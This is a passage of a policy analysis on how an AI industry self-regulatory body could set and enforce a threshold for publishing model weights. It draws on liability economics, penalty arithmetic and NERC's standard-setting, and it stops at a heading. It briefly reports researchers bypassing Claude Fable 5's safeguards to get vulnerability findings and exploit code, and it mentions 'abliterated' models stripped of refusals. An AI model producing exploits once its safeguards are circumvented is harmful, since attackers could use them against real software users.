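Still, AI companies sometimes delay products they want to sell without a regulator forcing them to. OpenAI said in November that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Neither decision shows what a company would do about weights, though, since a developer can resume training after a pause and loses only time.

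### Could these policies become a shared threshold?

Other developers have policies that could contribute to a common rule. METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities, compares published policies, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Common elements include thresholds at which a capability would pose severe risks, measures to protect weights from theft, and conditions for halting a planned deployment. A developer could count publishing weights as a deployment and apply the same conditions to it. Alibaba has already kept the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model private, though this does not commit it to withholding the weights of later models.

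The companies agree most about which dangers matter. The White House accord and DeepSeek's policy both include cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, so a first threshold could cover those. Manipulation and loss of control could wait, because DeepSeek's policy includes them but the accord does not name them as risk areas. Even an unenforced draft would save time later, as NERC's voluntary guidelines did.

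Agreeing on a test would be much harder. DeepSeek compares its models with others, the White House has not clearly defined its standard, and the accord leaves each company "responsible for developing its own technology safely". Two developers could test equally dangerous models in different ways and, in good faith, reach opposite conclusions about publishing them. A shared threshold would require every developer to run the same tests on models without their filters, and to use a limit on danger that did not rise whenever somebody published a stronger model.

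Enforcement would also require a judge from outside the company and a penalty for ignoring the judge's decisions. At present, a developer that wants to publish a model above its own threshold can simply rewrite its policy first. Under a shared agreement, it would need the other members' consent to make that change. However, separate policies carry much less antitrust risk.

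## Approval before release or punishment after it

An outside judge could step in before or after a release. Under pre-clearance, a developer needs approval before it publishes a model's weights. Under an after-the-fact sanction, the developer decides for itself whether to publish, and the enforcer punishes it if the model was above the threshold. Pre-clearance seems to suit weight releases because nobody can recall the weights once they are published. But it delays harmless models and gives officials a veto they could abuse, and a developer can ignore it.

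### Four tests for choosing between them

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability, which makes people pay for harm after they cause it, with regulation, which controls their behaviour beforehand. The better choice depends on whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the parties could pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

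Liability works well when private parties know more than regulators about the risks they create. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives the example of someone chopping down a tree in his own backyard, who knows far better than any official whether it might hit the neighbour's garage. A regulator who cannot see each person's circumstances has to set one standard for everyone, which will be too strict for some and too lenient for others. An AI developer knows how it trained its model and which tests the model nearly failed. But government specialists may know more about weapons, some of it classified, and neither side can be sure what strangers will do with the weights. These differences in knowledge don't clearly favour liability or regulation, but they are a good reason for developers and government specialists to test models together.

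Liability deters less when people can't pay for the harm they cause, because a claim larger than their assets gives them no further reason to be careful. Shavell gives an example in which an accident does between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. If the people who cause accidents have $80,000 each and face a 90% chance of a lawsuit, liability alone works better than regulation alone. If they have $60,000 and a 50% chance, regulation works better. A developer whose model helped someone start a pandemic would be far less able to cover the harm than either group, since it could be many times what the company is worth.

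The developer might also escape a lawsuit altogether. Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that the law holds people liable only for losses they caused. Victims of an attack would have to identify the model the attackers used, which someone had probably modified, and perhaps show that no other model would have sufficed. The developer might also be in a country whose courts would not help the victims.

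Administrative cost is the only consideration that favours punishment after release over approval before it. A regulator has to check everyone, while courts act only when harm occurs. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, infers from this that courts should also examine behaviour in more detail than regulators do. This saving in administration is small for frontier AI, because there are perhaps a dozen developers and they spend so much on training a model that even an expensive review would add little.

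Weight release therefore resembles the health and environmental hazards that Shavell thinks the law should regulate directly. But the liability he describes applies only after harm occurs, whereas an SRO enforcing a weight-release agreement could punish the release itself the next day. It would not have to trace an attack to a model, because everyone can see who published the weights. It would still have trouble punishing a developer that could not pay.

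### How large the penalty would have to be

People in Shavell's 1983 model multiply the chance of a lawsuit by the harm they would cause or the assets they own, whichever is smaller. Similar reasoning gives a condition for weight release. A developer that cares only about money will hold back only if:

*chance of punishment × largest penalty the enforcer can collect > gain from publishing*

The left side is P, the expected penalty in the earlier table. The gain is how much more the developer earns by publishing the weights than by keeping them private.

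Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has revenue of $20 billion a year and would gain $2 billion by publishing a model above the threshold. The SRO has an 80% chance of proving its case and having a fine upheld. It could charge a daily fine at NERC's ceiling of about $1.58 million for a full year, or take a share of the developer's annual revenue. It could also shut the developer out of the American market, which would cost the developer $5 billion in profit. The chance of a shutout is only 50%, because the supervisor would hesitate to cut off the developer's customers.

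| Penalty | Cost if imposed | Chance | Expected cost | More than the $2bn gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERC-sized daily fine for a year | $0.58bn | 80% | $0.46bn | No |
| 10% of annual revenue | $2bn | 80% | $1.6bn | No |
| 15% of annual revenue | $3bn | 80% | $2.4bn | Yes |
| Loss of the American market | $5bn | 50% | $2.5bn | Yes |

The daily fine would fail even if punishment were certain, because the developer would pay $0.58 billion to gain $2 billion. Better detection would not help, because the SRO already knows who published the weights. The SRO would need a fine of more than $2.5 billion, or 12.5% of revenue, which is the developer's gain divided by the chance of punishment. Shavell sets damages in much the same way, but divides the harm rather than the gain.

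The market ban deters this developer because it sells a lot to Americans. A foreign developer with only $500 million of American profit at stake would face an expected loss of $250 million, and would publish. A start-up with $300 million in assets would lose at most that amount to a $2.5 billion fine. Its owners might accept that risk if publishing could make the company worth billions.

Many developers also care about their reputations and do not want to contribute to a disaster, so a smaller penalty might be enough to deter them. But an SRO has to set its penalties high enough to deter its least scrupulous member.

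### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The American government intervened after the release of a hosted model in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that it offered only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

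On 12 June the government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off both models, even inside the United States. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and responses, to block the technique. According to Anthropic, the classifier stops it more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government allowed a set of American organizations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 was available again on 1 July, as Bove (2026) also reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

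If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, people would have had three days to download them before the order arrived, and neither the order nor the new classifier would have affected their copies. Regulators can therefore let developers launch many hosted models first and intervene later, and reserve pre-clearance for weight releases.

The suspension may also have been a false alarm. Anthropic reports that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion. If Anthropic is right, the government took a product away from all its users for more than two weeks over a capability that weaker models already had. Anthropic adds that governments have no agreed standard for how serious a safeguard failure must be before they act.

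### The case against pre-clearance

The most immediate drawback of approval before release is delay. Hassabis proposes a review of up to 30 days, which is a long time for open-weight developers, since rivals caught up with gpt-oss within weeks. But if every member has to wait 30 days, members lose ground only to developers that haven't joined. Users would notice the wait less than developers would, because people who rely on open models are used to waiting. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trailed the best closed ones by roughly 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, though the gap may well be smaller now.

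Frequent updates would be a bigger problem. A developer that revised its model every month would have a newer version ready each time the old one cleared review. The rule would have to exempt small changes, and developers would then argue about which changes were small. Thirty days may also be too short for a thorough test. Anthropic and the government took 18 days to resolve a dispute over one reported technique, and a reviewer of weights would have to try many techniques and also retrain the model.

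False alarms would be common even with a good test, because most models would be harmless. Suppose that 10 of 200 models are above the threshold. A test that catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will flag 28 models, 19 of them harmless. A second round of testing could clear many of the harmless ones, but would take more time.

Anthropic accepted a similar tradeoff when it set Fable 5's classifiers to block many harmless requests in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. A reviewer of weights has a stronger reason to be cautious, since it cannot correct a mistaken approval. However, that caution would burden open-weight developers and the people who build on their models.

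Trade secrets could leak as well, because reviewers would see unreleased models and perhaps details of how developers trained them. In an SRO, some of those reviewers might come from a competitor. Thomas would borrow engineers from member companies to help draft rules but, sensibly, would leave testing to a separate enforcement staff. An open-weight developer has less to hide than others because it plans to release the model in a few weeks. It would mainly need to protect its training data and methods. Reviewers could often do without those if they tested the model on the developer's own servers.

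The hardest objection to answer is that officials could abuse approval before release for political ends. A company that needs approval for every release has a reason to stay on good terms with whoever grants it, and an official could delay a release because the company had criticized the president. Bove describes a "fragile truce" between Anthropic and the administration after the Fable 5 dispute, which is a bad relationship for a company to have with its safety regulator. A published threshold, written reasons for each decision and a quick appeal to a court would make abuse harder.

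But the government put pressure on both Anthropic and OpenAI without any pre-clearance law. Officials can interfere whether or not such a law exists, and a formal pre-clearance system would at least leave a record that a court could examine.

The law would also have to settle what happens when a reviewer misses its deadline. An administration could make the rule ineffective by understaffing the reviewer if approval were automatic, or block a company by doing nothing if refusal were automatic. For weights, the safer default is to keep them private and let the developer ask a court to order a decision within days.

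### Why pre-clearance also needs a penalty

A developer already has the file and can upload it at any time, though both supporters and critics of pre-clearance tend to assume that it will wait for an answer. If publishing is worth $2 billion and the fine for skipping the review is $100 million, a developer that cares only about money will skip it. Pre-clearance therefore has the same requirement as punishment after release: the penalty must outweigh the gain from publishing. Thomas noticed that most of the 2026 plans include no penalty for skipping the review.

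Shavell's model makes the same assumption, that people must meet the regulator's standard before they can engage in the activity. He says in a footnote that imperfect enforcement would not essentially change the analysis. That is reasonable for a large population, where a few violators add little to the total harm, but much less so for a dozen AI developers, because a single release could cause most of the harm that the agreement exists to prevent.

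Pre-clearance does make the penalty easier to impose, because the SRO only has to show that the developer published without approval. Otherwise it has to prove that the model was above the threshold, and the developer can bring its own experts to dispute the tests. If pre-clearance raised the chance of punishment in the earlier example from 80% to 95%, the fine needed to deter the developer would fall from $2.5 billion to about $2.1 billion. A fine of 10% of revenue would still be slightly too small.

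A review also gives the developer a chance to fix the model. Anthropic used the Fable 5 suspension to train a better classifier, but a developer of open weights would have to change the model itself, for example by removing dangerous knowledge or publishing a weaker version. If neither worked, the developer could still sell the model as a hosted service. A sanction after release offers none of these chances because the dangerous version is already public by the time the SRO acts.

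Approval would also help other companies decide which models to accept. A hosting site cannot easily work out whether a new model could help someone build a weapon, but it can check a list of approved models before it accepts the file. Cloud providers and business customers could use the same list. All of them could support the reviewer by refusing an unapproved model on the first day, before any hearing or appeal.

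Developers may want approval if it protects them in court. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that when an innovation is worth more to society than to the firm behind it, safety standards set in advance can benefit society by reducing the risk of lawsuits. Open weights fit that description because many people benefit from them without paying the developer. A developer worried about lawsuits might keep a useful model private, and approval could reassure it enough to publish.

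Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that meeting the standard should sometimes rule out liability entirely and sometimes only reduce the penalty. For weight releases, reducing the penalty seems wiser, because full immunity would leave a developer with little reason to report a danger that the reviewers had missed.

### Staged release and forfeited deposits

A developer can also release a model in stages. It might offer the model through its own servers first, then let vetted researchers work with the weights, and publish them only if no alarming problems appear. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which developers share more as the evidence of safety improves. The early stages can reveal faults that testing before launch missed. Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its release.

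However, the hosted stage reveals little about how the model will behave after someone retrains it. Özcan and colleagues cite a study finding that even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training, and that standard tests often fail to detect this. The researchers in the second stage should therefore be free to retrain the model, preferably on the developer's servers so that no copies leak. Staged release also makes delay cheaper, because the developer can earn money from the hosted version in the meantime. The last stage is still irreversible, and a developer losing customers to a rival may be tempted to skip straight to it.

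Deposits deal with developers that could not pay a fine. Each member would hand over money in advance and lose the deposit if it published without approval. Shavell lists a similar remedy, a minimum level of assets for anyone who wants to engage in a dangerous activity. A deposit also makes slow appeals less of a problem, because the developer can't get at the money while the supervisor reviews the case.

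In the earlier example, with a 95% chance of punishment, the deposit would have to be above $2.1 billion. If borrowing that money cost 4 percentage points more than the deposit earned, the deposit would cost the developer about $84 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue could afford this, but a start-up could not. Deposits this large would leave the market to the largest developers, as critics of AI regulation fear.

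A bank or insurer could guarantee the money for a fee instead, and it would have its own reason to inspect the start-up first. Smaller deposits for smaller companies would be fairer, but a small company can gain as much as a large one from publishing a dangerous model.

The size of the deposit is also hard to set in advance. The temptation to publish grows once a rival has done so, and a deposit that was large enough when it was set might later be too small. A developer could also sue a voluntary SRO to recover its deposit, arguing that the forfeiture was an excessive contractual penalty. A statute could remove that risk. Under either arrangement, the deposit would not deter a holdout, because a holdout would not have paid one.

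## Which sanctions would deter an AI developer

A self-regulatory body for AI could punish a member with fines, bad publicity or expulsion. Insurers, government buyers, cloud providers and hosting sites could add penalties, and Congress could forbid businesses to use uncleared models. Most of these penalties would hurt only a developer that wants to stay in the body or needs American customers. The strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, which may not want membership or American customers.

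### What the body could do by itself

A self-regulatory organization needs no law to fine its members if they have signed a contract that provides for fines. But it would have to sue a member that refused to pay, which could take years. If members paid a deposit in advance, the organization could keep it immediately. To deter a developer, the fine or lost deposit would have to be larger than what the developer gained by publishing the weights, which could mean billions of dollars.

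The contract should also let the body hold the deposit for some time after a member resigns, perhaps a year, and keep it if the former member publishes a model above the threshold. Otherwise a developer could resign, collect its deposit and publish the next day.

Publicity is fast, needs no law and reaches developers everywhere, but some developers might welcome it. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it advertised the model's skill at finding security flaws, so an SRO's warning that the model was dangerously good at hacking would mostly have repeated Z.ai's own marketing. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that Z.ai claimed 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws in code, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai also said the model's hacking abilities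 had grown faster than expected. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4, up from 24.4 for the previous version.

Z.ai seems to care about looking responsible. It held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to run safety checks and strengthen the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release. But Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, and the model was still good at hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October report in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet shipped to users.

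How much a developer loses by being expelled depends on how much it benefits from membership. Members could, for example, warn one another about hacking attempts and about distillation, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Those warnings would matter less to a company that publishes its weights, and so already gives its model away, than to one that sells hosted models.

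Membership could also bring legal protection. Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act, which gives him powers over industry for national defence, to sponsor an agreement among developers that would be exempt from antitrust liability. A company that left would lose the exemption, but it would have little need for it once it stopped coordinating with its rivals.

### Legal protection in return for open releases

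*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, proposes using the same protection, an antitrust safe harbour, to get more weights published. The leading American labs want this legal guarantee that they can cooperate against security threats such as theft and distillation without being sued. Labs that claimed it would have to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations.

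The argument for the schedule is commercial. American companies publish weights irregularly, so developers who want to plan ahead build on Chinese models. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads and American ones for 36.5%. Regular American releases would give those developers an alternative, and competition among hosting companies would keep prices down.

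The trade also partly addresses distrust of cooperation between the labs. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, warns against letting AI companies form a "safety cartel". Such a cartel would have trouble keeping prices high if its members had to give away good models on a schedule.

This arrangement could use a weight-release threshold as the pass mark in the risk evaluation. Labs would release the weights of models whose risk falls below it and withhold the rest. A failed evaluation would have to delay the release without ending the lab's protection. Otherwise, labs would press the evaluators to pass every model.

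The Manhattan Institute admits that the range of suitable models is narrow, since each must beat the Chinese alternatives and still be safe to publish. If Chinese developers published models above the threshold, the range might disappear, at least in the areas the threshold covered. The safe harbour also appeals most to labs that keep their best weights private. A developer whose business depends on publishing has less to protect from theft, so the threat of losing the safe harbour would deter it less.

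### Insurers and government buyers

An insurer could charge more, or refuse cover, if a developer published a model above the threshold, much as INPO's insurer demanded inspection reports from nuclear utilities. This needs no law, but the insurer would usually have to wait until the policy came up for renewal. It might also see little reason to raise the price if it expected few claims because victims could rarely trace an attack to a particular model. Rich developers can also do without insurance unless a law requires it.

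Government buyers could act more predictably. Thomas suggests that the executive branch require federal contractors to comply with the SRO's standards once CAISI has approved them. This would not need Congress either, and it would work on a developer that had left the SRO. Agencies would also have to stop using the offending model through other companies, since anyone can host published weights. But the developer would lose only its sales to the government, and a Chinese developer presumably has few or none.

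### Who hosts open weights, and what they want

Hugging Face is the most important gatekeeper. It has more than 18 million developers and 3 million models, according to Infobae's *La salida de Jensen Huang de Nvidia pone en duda el apoyo* (2026). It could remove a model within minutes of deciding to, without any new law.

Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Some of that money will go to Nvidia's competitors AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, which had invested in the site, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026). The companies expect to close the sale in the first half of 2027. The Justice Department has asked whether the sale would let Nvidia take control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources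 say*.

Nvidia makes money when people download models, because they have to run them on their own or rented computers, which usually contain Nvidia's chips (Fortune, 2026). Large customers such as Google and OpenAI are designing their own chips, so Nvidia has a growing interest in everyone else running and training models independently. Infobae reports that Nvidia has committed $26 billion over five years to open models. Nvidia has also warned investors that government restrictions on open-source and Chinese models could hurt its business, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*.

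Nvidia has also made promises that would be hard to reconcile with a threshold. It said Hugging Face would keep supporting open-weight models "from every model builder". Inside the Suits, a small site that tracks corporate promises, notes in *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026) that the company's securities filing includes a pledge to let people keep uploading and downloading the models they choose.

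Jensen Huang, who made those promises, resigned as chief executive in November, and Nvidia has not said whether its plans will change. But Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, responded by promising to fight for open-source AI "harder than ever", according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*. The site already carries many "abliterated" models, copies altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. Hugging Face would presumably obey a law against hosting dangerous models, but it has shown no sign of wanting to enforce a threshold voluntarily.

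Cloud providers have more mixed interests. Amazon, Microsoft and smaller firms such as Together AI and Fireworks run open models for paying customers, so a popular new release brings them business. Microsoft signed the July statement against prohibiting open weights, as Mint reports. But a cloud provider that sells its own hosted models might welcome a reason not to host a free competitor.

Cloud providers' refusal to host a model would matter because frontier models are hard to run on one's own hardware. Cornelißen gives 217 GB as the minimum for GLM-5.3 and calls the hardware requirement brutal. Many businesses would therefore give up on a model that no cloud provider offered. A determined criminal group could still buy the hardware, or rent it without telling the provider which model it was running.

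Chip suppliers could refuse to sell to a developer that broke the agreement. The developer's existing chips would keep working, so the refusal would hinder its next model more than the one it had just published. The main supplier would again be Nvidia, which generally encourages developers to publish weights and would have to turn away a customer for doing so.

Technology companies sometimes cut off business partners without being ordered to. OpenAI announced that it would withdraw its models from the coding tool Cursor in November 2026, after SpaceX bought the company behind it, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). But OpenAI was protecting itself from a company controlled by a rival, whereas gatekeepers enforcing a threshold would give up revenue largely to protect others. If they agreed among themselves to refuse to serve a developer,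 they could also be sued under the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, as Lawfare explains.

### Copies that pass directly between users

Even if every gatekeeper removed a dangerous model the day after its release, people who had already downloaded it could still send it to one another. Peer-to-peer software lets users' computers exchange pieces of the file directly, so there is no central site to shut down.

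GLM-5.3 has about 744 billion parameters, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*. Z.ai publishes them at one byte each, so the file is roughly 744 GB. Copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about an hour and forty minutes. If everyone who had the file passed on one copy every two hours, a single copy would become 4,096 within a day.

A journalist quoted by Tech Policy Press argues that a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, because bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway. The article replies that governments ban guns even though criminals still get them, and that the bans save lives. The comparison is fair for casual misuse, since many people wouldn't bother to find a banned model or buy the hardware to run it. But weights, unlike guns, can be copied thousands of times in a day, and one capable group with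 one copy might cause a disaster.

A legal bar on commercial use, such as Thomas's registry for companies that deploy open models, would also leave the released weights in circulation, so it would mainly serve as a deterrent. Regulated companies would obey it from the day it took effect, and it would affect foreign developers because their American customers would have to comply.

Developers can already impose a weaker version of this through their licences. The licence for GLM-5.3 requires companies that host the model for customers and have revenue above a set amount to pass a security review by Z.ai. An SRO could ask its members to include similar terms, though criminals would ignore them.

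The table compares all these levers.

| Lever | Who holds it | New law needed? | Speed | Whom it reaches | Works on a firm that quits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractual fine | SRO | No | Slow if the firm won't pay | Members | Only for earlier breaches |
| Deposit | SRO | No, but a law would make forfeiture safer | Immediate | Members that have paid in | Yes, while the SRO keeps the money |
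| Publicity | SRO | No | Same day | Everyone | Weakly |
| Expulsion | SRO | Only for compulsory membership | Immediate by contract, slower under a statute | Members | No |
| Loss of threat information | SRO | No | Immediate | Mainly members with hosted models | No |
| Loss of antitrust protection | Government | Perhaps not, if the president uses existing powers | Depends on the terms | Firms that coordinate with rivals | No |
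| Insurance terms | Insurers | No | Usually at renewal | Firms that want cover | Yes, if insurers expect claims |
| Government procurement | Federal agencies | No | From the next contract | Firms that sell to the government | Yes |
| Refusal by hosting sites and clouds | Hugging Face, Amazon, Microsoft and others | No | Hours or days | Any developer that needs them | Yes, if they agree to act |
| Refusal by chip suppliers | Mainly Nvidia | No | Months | Firms that need more chips | Yes, if they agree to act |
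| Bar on commercial use | Congress and the supervisor | Yes | Immediate once in force | American businesses, and developers that want their custom | Yes |

### How much time members' restraint would buy

If every member withheld its weights but a developer outside the agreement did not, the agreement would only delay the release of dangerous open weights. The length of the delay would depend on how far that developer was behind the members.

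In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on a set of 70 short tasks. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI says safeguards caused little trouble in the tests. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers asked again.

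Epoch AI's latest estimate, from 16 October, puts the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. The gap hasn't necessarily widened since July, when Epoch AI used a different measure and model. Across all capabilities, Epoch AI put the average gap since January 2026 at four months. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

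Suppose a closed model crosses the threshold today and a holdout publishes an equally dangerous open model four to seven months from now. The time gained depends on when a member would have published such a model without the agreement.

| When a member would have published | Delay if the holdout takes 4 months | Delay if the holdout takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 4 months | 7 months |
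| After 3 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| After 7 months or never | None | None |

The bottom row may be the most realistic for American members. The leading American labs generally don't publish even their older models, and Chinese companies make the strongest open models. An agreement without the Chinese companies might therefore bind only developers that were going to publish later or not at all.

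The agreement would achieve much more if the strongest Chinese developers joined. If the best remaining holdout were ten months behind the frontier, the agreement would delay open availability by three to six months compared with today. This estimate applies only to hacking, because AISI warns against assuming the same gap for other capabilities. The gap could also change, and AISI says its results don't predict whether open models will match the big improvements in hacking that two closed models made in April 2026.

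A gap of a few months could be useful. AISI describes it as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar models without safeguards. The gap would help much less against biological weapons if, as Amodei argues, defences take years to develop.

Members could perhaps lengthen the gap by making their hosted models harder to distil. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of a "large-scale" and "covert" operation to distil Anthropic's Fable model and build Kimi K3 (Sobolik, *America's NIMBY Problem with China*). If distillation is as important as Kratsios suggests, a competitor can learn a good deal from a hosted model even when its weights are withheld. Sharing warnings about suspicious accounts would then slow holdouts more than any threat to expel a member.

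### Developers in China

The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* points out that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June 2026, the day after export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Z.ai had presumably planned the release already, but the timing shows that American restrictions do little to constrain a Chinese developer. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues more generally that foreign open models will remain available whatever the United States does to its own developers.

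By April 2026, Chinese models were handling more than 45% of the weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes app developers' requests to many models, according to the Manhattan Institute. With a ban on commercial use, the models' developers would lose some American users. But when an American company hosts an open model, much of the revenue goes to the host, so the developer might lose more influence than income.

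The Chinese government could order a developer in China not to publish model weights, which no American gatekeeper can do. Its proposed export controls suggest that it might sometimes want to give such orders. But an American SRO would have no control over when it did, and the government might prefer to keep Chinese companies' lead in open models.

### Members that quit, and stolen weights

A member might resign just before releasing a model. The contract could require several months' notice and keep the threshold binding during that time. If the notice period were longer than the time by which open models lag behind closed ones, a developer outside the agreement would probably have published something comparable before the member was free to publish, so the member would have much less to gain by leaving. A court might also order the member to keep its promise until the notice expired, since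 money could not undo a release. A statute like NERC's would be simpler, because the developer could not resign from it.

If weights were stolen, the SRO could punish only the developer that lost them, because the thieves would not be members. It should punish careless security, since a member could otherwise leave the weights poorly guarded and call their release a theft. But it should reduce the penalty for prompt reporting, as NERC does, because developers might otherwise hide thefts. Hosting sites would be more helpful than after a deliberate release, because the owner would be asking them to remove the file. Users would still circulate copies, so security inspections before a theft would be more useful than sanctions after it.

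### What still works on a firm willing to leave

A deposit that the SRO held even after a member resigned would deter an American developer if it were large enough and a court let the SRO keep it. Losing federal contracts would add some deterrence. A bar on commercial use is potentially the strongest threat, because it would apply to the developer's model whether or not the developer was a member and would not depend on Nvidia or Microsoft acting against their own interests. It would also give hosting sites and cloud providers a legal reason to refuse the model.

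Without a new law, an SRO would have to rely on deposits, procurement and voluntary help from gatekeepers. That might be enough to deter a company that sells mainly to American businesses and government departments. A developer that has its own chips and sells mostly to customers in China could publish anyway, and its weights would be just as easy to download in the United States.

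## Who would write the threshold, and how

A weight-release body can punish a developer only for crossing a written threshold. AI developers know the most about writing one, but each would gain from a threshold that suited its own business. NERC has the same problem with utilities. It lets the industry vote on standards and leaves the final decision to a government agency. In 2026 it used this procedure to set a numerical threshold for AI data centres.

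### How NERC set a threshold for data centres

In 2024 a transmission fault in Virginia caused a voltage spike, and dozens of data centres switched to backup power to protect their chips. Grid operators suddenly lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand (Behr, *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks*, 2026). The grid coped, but NERC warned that the same incident in a bigger cluster could lead to cascading blackouts. NERC decided to write standards for large computing sites, and had to choose how large a site must be for the standards to apply.

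| Step | What happens | Data-centre standards, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | NERC's standards committee decides whether to take up a proposal | 18 March |
| Drafting | A team of specialists, mostly from industry, writes the text | From spring |
| Comment | Anyone can criticize the draft, and the team revises it | Last round closed 18 September |
| Ballot | Industry members vote | Passed by 15 October |
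| Adoption | NERC's independent board votes | By November |
| Federal review | FERC approves the standard or sends it back | Submitted in November |

On 1 April NERC proposed to cover sites that used at least 20 megawatts and connected to the grid at 60 kilovolts (Climate Solutions Law, *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments*, 2026). It changed the proposal after the industry commented. The final ballot version covered sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026).

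Unlike the first draft, the final one does not cover a 30-megawatt site, which spares smaller operators. But an engineer quoted by Behr worried less about any one data centre than about several close together disconnecting at once, and a size limit for single sites does not account for that risk.

FERC cannot write a standard for NERC, but it can order NERC to submit one on a given subject by a set date. It did so on 16 July in *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026). NERC had already promised to finish by the end of the year, but FERC wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". FERC let NERC begin with the most essential requirements and asked for a plan for the rest by 1 March 2027.

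NERC met the deadline. It submitted its proposal in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*), about eight months after the committee approved the request. The standards are not binding until FERC approves them.

Eight months is fast for NERC, which took an average of 21.7 months per standard in 2010. In 2023 FERC ordered standards for wind farms, solar plants and batteries, and split the work into three parts because there was so much of it (FERC, 2026). NERC's board adopted the second part in October 2025, and the last was due in November 2026, the American Public Power Association reports.

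An AI body would probably struggle to match NERC's eight months. NERC was setting a limit in megawatts, which any site can read off a meter. It had also consulted on a draft guideline the previous winter and received more than 800 comments (NERC, 2026). The main trade group for private utilities had urged NERC to regulate data centres, so many of the voters presumably wanted the rule and expected someone else to bear most of the burden. Even eight months would be slow for AI. The best open models are six or seven months behind the best hosted ones at hacking, so an open model could match the hosted model that prompted a new threshold before the threshold reached the supervisor.

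### Counting votes by group

NERC's voters belong to ten groups called segments, such as transmission owners, power generators and large customers. Each segment generally has the same weight, however many members it has. A standard passes if at least 75% of registered voters respond and two-thirds of the weighted vote is in favour.

NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024) includes an imaginary ballot with 346 votes in favour and 116 against, or 75% support by a simple count. But the largest segment, with 240 votes, counts no more than a segment with ten, so the weighted result is 68.6%, which only just passes. The standard would fail if two supporters in one of the ten-vote segments switched to voting against it, whereas in the largest segment it would take 38.

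Under NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2023), no single interest group should be able to defeat a proposal. If all ten segments take part, each has 10% of the vote, so one segment cannot defeat a proposal alone, but four voting solidly against it can. Large utilities have votes in up to five segments, so they can still block a proposal.

### Seven developers vote on a threshold

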